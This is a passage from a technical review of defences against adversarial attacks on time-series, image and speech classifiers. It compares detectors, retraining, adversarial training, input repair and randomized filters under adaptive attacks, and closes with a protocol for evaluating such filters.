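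Four years later, Bryniarski and colleagues tested four newer detectors at false alarm rates of both 5% and 50%. At 50%, a detector rejects half of all originals, so an attack succeeds only if the detector scores the attacked image as more normal than a typical original. The last column of the table shows results for the larger of their two budgets.

| What the detector checks | Success in its own evaluation | Orthogonal attack, 50% false alarms |
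|---|---|---|
| Traps planted in the classifier to attract attacks | 2% | 92% |
| Activity in the classifier's inner layers | At most 13% | 72% |
| Disagreement with a second, transformed classifier | At most 9% | 98% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 62% |

The last detector most resembles a filter for jagged series. Bryniarski and colleagues had to replace its final classifier with a small neural network, so the result is less direct than the others. They found it hard to push scores below those of the original images, but matching those scores was enough to evade the detector.

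### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often include an adaptive attack in their own evaluations. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. Under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 that targeted the classifier and the detector together, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% at a 5% false alarm rate. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, the larger budget that Bryniarski and colleagues used.

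This is better than zero, but the attack still succeeded on more than three-quarters of the images. The figure also passes Tramèr's test easily, because it implies a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% at half the budget, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. Such a modest claim is much easier to believe than the near-perfect detection rates in earlier papers.

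*USAD* (2026) tests a detector that compares batches of images, again with an attacker who has full access to both models. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, with equal weight on each. Bryniarski and colleagues warn that a plain sum like this can waste the budget on one goal, so surviving it would be weaker evidence than surviving an attack that alternates between the two. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, also ends its evaluation with attacks on both models, on the grounds that detectors often look reliable until an attack takes them into account.

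### What the arguments leave open

A small budget limits what the attacker can do, but it doesn't necessarily hide the attack. Suppose the originals are a known shape plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker adds the same alternating $\pm\varepsilon$ every time. The best possible accuracy is then

$$\frac{1+V}{2} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

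where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a series of 150 values with $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives 89% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 64% at 0.03 and 55% at 0.01. With noise of 0.02, an ideal filter would be 99.9% accurate even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. These are optimistic figures, because real originals vary in shape and an attacker can use a different pattern for each one. Still, the result depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the noise and on the length of the series, not on the budget alone.

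Tramèr's theorem also gives less reason to doubt a filter at small budgets. A filter that stops every attack at a tiny $\varepsilon$ implies only a classifier that is robust to tiny changes, which is not a breakthrough.

Real attackers may face limits other than a cap on each value, and the theorem doesn't cover some of them. Suppose an attacker may change one unbroken stretch of a series, and the budget limits the stretch's length. Changing step 1 or step 100 alone takes a stretch of length 1, but changing both takes a stretch of length 100, so the triangle inequality fails. Tramèr notes the same obstacle for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. Counting the changed steps, wherever they are, does give a valid distance.

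Detection and classification are closer in difficulty under some other limits on the attacker. For example, suppose a bank client can add up to $k$ transactions to the end of a record but can't alter earlier ones. Suppose also that the pipeline accepts and correctly classifies the original record, and either rejects or correctly classifies every extension of it by up to $k$ transactions. The bank can then remove the last transaction repeatedly until the pipeline accepts the record. The first accepted version is either the original or an extension of it, so its class is correct. This method takes at most $k+1$ checks and works against all $k$ added transactions, rather than only half as many. Fursov and colleagues trained discriminators on appended transactions but tested them only against attacks that didn't take them into account, so it isn't known whether these discriminators meet the condition.

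Neither argument implies that a filter without a guarantee is useless. If the attacker has a fixed budget, a filter that makes the necessary perturbation 13% larger will stop the attacks that this increase pushes over the budget. Carlini and Wagner report average increases, which aren't enough to work out how many attacks that would be. The extra size also matters more if people would notice it. On digits, the largest increases began to make the attack visible, but on CIFAR-10 people still couldn't see the perturbations when the randomly thinned classifier forced them to be about five times as large.

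## What the defender can do in reply

Sokerin and colleagues tested their adapted attacks on discriminators that stayed fixed. A defender could respond by retraining the filter, making the classifier harder to fool, or adding other checks. Researchers have tested most of these defenses on images or speech, so it is less certain how well they would work on time series.

### Retraining the filter

The obvious reply is to train the discriminator $D$ on the attacks that evade it. The defender wants a $D$ that does well even against the worst perturbation $\eta$ for each original, which gives a min-max objective:

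$$\min_D \sum_i \Big[-\log\big(1-D(x_i)\big) + \max_{\eta}\big(-\log D(x_i+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is taken over every perturbation within the budget that makes the classifier $f$ return a wrong class. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the lowest score, and the defender then adjusts $D$ to raise that score. Neither side can find its exact optimum with neural networks, so in practice training alternates between the two.

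Metzen and colleagues did this for their image detector in 2017:

1. Freeze the classifier and take a small batch of training images.
2. Select each image for attack with probability one half.
3. Draw a weight $\sigma$ at random between 0 and 1, and attack the selected images using the current detector. The classifier's gradient signs get the weight $1-\sigma$ and the detector's get $\sigma$.
4. Update the detector on the batch, then repeat with the next one.

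The same image receives a different perturbation each time it comes up, because the detector has changed since the last time.

This alternation may never settle, because the training data depend on $D$ instead of staying fixed as in ordinary training. Suppose an attacker can fool $f$ with either a sawtooth or a slow drift. If $D$ learns to reject sawtooths, the attacker switches to drifts. The new batches then contain no sawtooths, so $D$ may stop rejecting them, and the attacker can switch back. $D$ could reject both, but if each check rejects 5% of originals, the two together could reject up to 10%.

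Metzen and colleagues recognised this risk but found that training converged without careful tuning. Drawing $\sigma$ at random may have helped, since it keeps nearly plain attacks in the training data alongside ones aimed mostly at the detector.

The accuracy of more than 70% mentioned earlier held for all eleven tested values of $\sigma$, counting only attacks that fooled the classifier. This clearly improves on the original detector, but a detector with 70% accuracy and equal error rates still misses 30% of successful attacks and rejects 30% of originals. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar method with PGD and reports that its detector became robust to PGD, the same attack used in training.

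The time-series studies described earlier took only some of the steps needed to train a filter against adaptive attacks. Sokerin and colleagues retrained $D$ in rounds, but on weaker versions of a plain attack. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their interval attack, but that attack never used the filter's output.

Small datasets would make the alternation harder. On Coffee, $D$ would be trained on new attacked series in every round but the same 28 originals. It could learn to accept those 28 and reject almost anything else, and the problem would not show until $D$ was given new originals.

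### A harder test of min-max training

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences. One of these uses min-max training to build a separate detector for each class. The "dog" detector, for example, learns to accept original images of dogs and reject perturbed images of everything else. The classifier first predicts a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image.

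The defence's designers had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their own attacks too. But the loss in the designers' attack was flawed. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. If the classifier had mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack might raise the "truck" score, which the pipeline would not check.

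The replacement attack picks one wrong class, pushes the classifier towards it, and then raises only that class's detector score. It repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. At a 5% false alarm rate, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence drops the classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than that of a classifier trained on PGD attacks with no detector.

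The 11% and 37% are better than nothing, and Tramèr and colleagues think they are close to the true values. Doubling the number of attack steps and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They also suggest that the training attack was too weak, so a stronger one might produce better detectors.

### Strengthening the classifier

The defender can also train $f$ itself on attacked series with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Pialla and colleagues tried this across the UCR archive with their smooth attack. For each dataset, they added an attacked copy of every training series and retrained InceptionTime. The attack's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, reaching zero on 72 of them, and stayed the same on the other six.

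The meaning of these results depends on whether the team generated new attacks against the retrained network. Perturbations made for the old network could fail on the new one simply because its parameters are different. Pialla and colleagues write that the attack could not perturb any sample after training, which suggests that they reran it, but they don't say so.

Zero success with the smooth attack doesn't mean that the retrained network is robust. The attack penalises large or jagged perturbations but sets no hard cap on them. When the team reduced the penalty on size for the Beef and Car datasets, the attack on the original network succeeded more often. An attacker facing the retrained network could do the same, or switch to BIM. The team tested only the smooth attack, and they suggest that it was easy to defend against because the perturbed series stay so close to the originals.

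The success rate is also incomplete without the accuracy on original series, which Pialla and colleagues do not discuss for the retrained network. They count an attack as successful if it changes the prediction, so a network that assigned every series to the same class would have a success rate of zero.

Adversarial training has a better record on images than most defences. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that it performs poorly but is one of the few defences that keep any advantage under the tests Tramèr and colleagues recommend. It works best when training regenerates the attacks as the network changes, as in the min-max training of $D$. Adding one fixed set of attacked copies, as Pialla and colleagues did, takes less computation but lets the network adapt to those particular perturbations.

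A stronger classifier could also help the filter. If the attacker needs a sawtooth twice as high to fool $f$, the sawtooth adds four times as much to the smoothness measure $s$, so $D$ should find it easier to detect. But the defender would have to retrain $D$ on attacks against the new $f$, because these may leave different traces. Combining defences can also reduce robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

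### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

A defender can detect some attacks without training a discriminator. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) protects speech recognition by transcribing each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation that should preserve the words. If the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold, it flags the recording as adversarial. The idea is that a perturbation is finely tuned to the exact input, so a small change often breaks it but has little effect on the transcript of ordinary speech.

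Three of the five transformations tested are simple: lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it, rounding the values, and damping very high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the recording from a summary of what matters for hearing or speech. One uses a Mel spectrogram, which groups frequencies roughly as the ear does, and the other uses linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the human vocal tract.

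In the adaptive test, the attacker had to make both the original recording and its transformed version produce the same chosen phrase. The table gives detection accuracy on 100 recordings and their attacked copies. The cap starts at 500, on a scale from about −32,768 to 32,768.

| Transformation | Accuracy, unadapted attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attack, cap of 500 | Average largest change when accuracy reached 50% |
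|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 88–100% | 50% | 342 |
| Rounding | 88–99% | 50% | 215 |
| Frequency damping | 86–100% | 50% | 92 |
| Mel spectrogram | 92–100% | 95.5% | 2,461 |
| LPC | 83–100% | 86% | 2,167 |

Without a defence, the attack needed an average change of only 81. Frequency damping therefore added almost no protection, although it had seemed as good as the others against unadapted attacks. The Mel and LPC detectors worked much better. To defeat them, the attacker had to add noise that people could clearly hear.

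The exact noise level at which each detector fails is uncertain, because Hussain and colleagues tried only caps of 500, 1,000 and 4,000. At 1,000 the Mel detector was still 84% accurate and the LPC detector 72.5%, so both failed somewhere between 1,000 and the values in the table. The same team designed both the defence and the attack, and a better attack might need less noise. A common shortcut, which treats $g$ as if it left the recording unchanged when computing the gradient, failed against Mel and LPC. The team therefore built versions of both that the attack could differentiate, without which the two detectors would have looked stronger than they were.

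An earlier speech detector shows how much the choice of attack matters. It compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. Its designers found that it held up fairly well against three kinds of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues then evaded it every time, and the median size of the largest change rose only from 41 to 46. Their attack pushed the transcript of the first part directly towards the start of the chosen phrase, because matching it to the current full transcript would have made the goals of producing the phrase and evading the detector conflict.

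The Mel and LPC results may not carry over to time-series classification. Hussain and colleagues argue that speech is harder to attack because the original and transformed audio must both give the attacker's intended output at every moment, while an image attack only has to produce the same wrong class for both versions. A heart-trace classifier also returns a single class, so it is more like an image classifier in this respect.

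The choice of $g$ would matter too. A three-point moving average shrinks an alternating perturbation of ±0.1 to ±0.033, which might well restore the original prediction and reveal the attack. But it preserves 99.5% of the amplitude of a sine wave with a period of 50 steps, so an attacker who used a slow wave would get nearly the same output before and after smoothing.

### Repairing the input

The defender can try to remove the perturbation from a suspicious series and classify the result, rather than reject the series. This is often called purification. Abdu-Aguye's 2025 thesis takes this approach, and the transformations in *WaveGuard* can sometimes remove perturbations too. In one recording, an attack had changed the transcript from "this is no place for you" to "hey google", and four of the five transformations restored the original sentence exactly. In another, where the attacker had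 made the perturbation robust to room acoustics, all five gave garbled transcripts. Neither attack took the transformations into account.

An adaptive attacker has fewer conditions to meet against repair than against comparison. To get past a comparison of single-class outputs, the attacker needs $f(x') = f(g(x')) \neq y$. If the system classifies only the repaired series, $f(g(x')) \neq y$ is enough.

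Tramèr and colleagues tested an image defence of this kind called ME-Net, which deletes random pixels, fills them in from the overall structure of the image, and classifies the result. Its designers had attacked it with approximate gradients, and a reproduction of their attack reduced accuracy to 35%, or 50% when the defence also used adversarial training. But each step of that attack followed the gradient for one random set of deleted pixels, which could mislead it for the next set. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random sets, accuracy fell to 15%, or 32% with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% with the same type of network.

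### Several filters chosen at random

The defender can also randomize the filter itself. *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2022) describes a system with a library of image filters, such as blurring and edge detection. A search algorithm looks for short, fast sequences of filters that catch many attacks, and the system switches between these sequences so that an attacker can't predict which one it will use. A second set of detectors checks whether the input looks typical of the class the classifier predicted.

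Individual filters are weak. On handwritten digits, each caught 50% to 75% of attacks, depending on the filter and the attack, and these figures don't account for false alarms. Combining filters should catch more attacks, but it also increases false alarms. Five independent filters that each reject 2% of original inputs would together reject 9.6% of them.

Dasgupta and Gupta claim that the full scheme resists adaptive attacks. Random selection helps against an attacker who targets one filter. Suppose the system picks one of five filters at random for each input, and a perturbation passes the filter it was built for 90% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. It gets through 42% of the time. If the attacker can submit it three times, with a new random choice each time, it would get through at least once 80% of the time.

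The attacker could also build one perturbation that evades all five filters, so that the random choice no longer matters. Whether this is possible within the budget depends on how different the filters are. Results for groups of classifiers are discouraging. One defence took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 1.5% by attacking the average of the networks' probabilities.

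### Switching to another classifier

*ReLATE+*, the framework from 2025 whose Fourier and wavelet detectors appeared earlier, responds to an attack by choosing a different classifier. It is designed for streaming data and has three stages:

1. The detectors judge whether a batch is clean, partly attacked or fully attacked.
2. If there is an attack, a second model assigns it to one of two groups. FGSM, BIM and similar methods form one group, and DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and ElasticNet (which favours sparse changes) form the other.
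3. The system finds the most similar dataset in its records, takes the three classifiers that did best there under that kind of attack, trains them on the new data and keeps the best.

The first stage correctly identified 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets, and the second was right about 89% of the time. On fully attacked data, attacks succeeded against the chosen classifier an average of 1.9 percentage points more often than against the best of 14 classifiers, and 16.3 points less often than against one picked at random. Choosing a classifier this way saved about three-quarters of the computation needed to test all 14.

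Choosing among existing classifiers doesn't make any of them more robust. On UWaveGestureLibrary, a set of hand gestures, attacks still succeeded 42.9% of the time against the chosen classifier. Detection also depends on a fairly large perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average share of series flagged from 82–93% to 43–58%, depending on the attack and detector. A batch with a share in that lower range counts as only partly attacked.

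None of the attacks took the detectors into account. An attacker who did could try to keep the flagged share of a batch below 13%, so that the system would treat it as clean, or imitate another group of attacks to influence which classifier the system chose.

### How to evaluate a filter

By 2020 nearly everyone tested their defences against adaptive attacks, which almost nobody had done in 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke or substantially weakened all 13 defences they chose. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that no standard attack can replace careful work on each defence. A filter therefore needs to be tested by someone who is trying to break it.

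For a time-series filter, a sound evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold $\tau$ on original series that played no part in training.
2. Choose a budget $\varepsilon$ and attack $f$ without the filter, as strongly as possible.
3. Attack $f$ and $D$ together with the same budget, trying several losses and starting points for each series. Count a success if any attempt fools $f$ and passes $D$.
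4. Report both success rates and the false alarm rate measured on new originals, then repeat with other budgets.

The comparison in step 4 shows how much the filter helps. Suppose attacks succeed on 90% of series without the filter, while with it a plain attack succeeds on 20% and an adaptive one on 70%. Someone who tested only the plain attack would conclude that the filter stops most attacks, but it lowers a capable attacker's success rate by only 20 points. Tramèr and colleagues recommend using attacks that ignore the defence only as a sanity check and reporting them in an appendix.

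The three rates should also come out in a particular order:

$$J_{\text{plain}} \;\le\; J_{\text{adaptive}} \;\le\; J_{\text{no filter}}$$

Any series that beats the whole pipeline also fools $f$ alone, so a violation of the second inequality means the attack on $f$ was too weak. If the adaptive attack does no better than the plain one, it is probably faulty. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a similar warning sign in a defence that blends each image with random others. Its designers' adaptive attack did only slightly better than their plain one and left accuracy at about 57%. An attack that included the blending step lowered it to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

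Another check is to remove the limit on how much an attacker can change a series. The attacker should then always succeed eventually, if only by submitting a real series from another class that the filter accepts. When the designers of the early speech detector reported less than 100% attack success without a limit, Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was flawed.

An attack can also look weak because it stopped too soon. One of the 13 defences, a group of deliberately diverse networks, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%. Restarts and a different type of attack reduced it to zero. BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum are so similar that using all three adds little, so the evaluator should include a different kind of attack, such as a query attack that needs no gradients.

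Tramèr and colleagues also describe an attack that works well against many detectors. The attacker picks a real input from another class and perturbs $x$ until its features inside the network match those of that input. Against a time-series filter, the attacker would need to match the features inside both $f$ and $D$. If the match is close, $D$ should score the perturbed series much as it would a real one.

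Existing studies of time-series filters meet only parts of this standard. Sokerin and colleagues don't report joint success, and Kim and colleagues' attack doesn't optimise against the filter.
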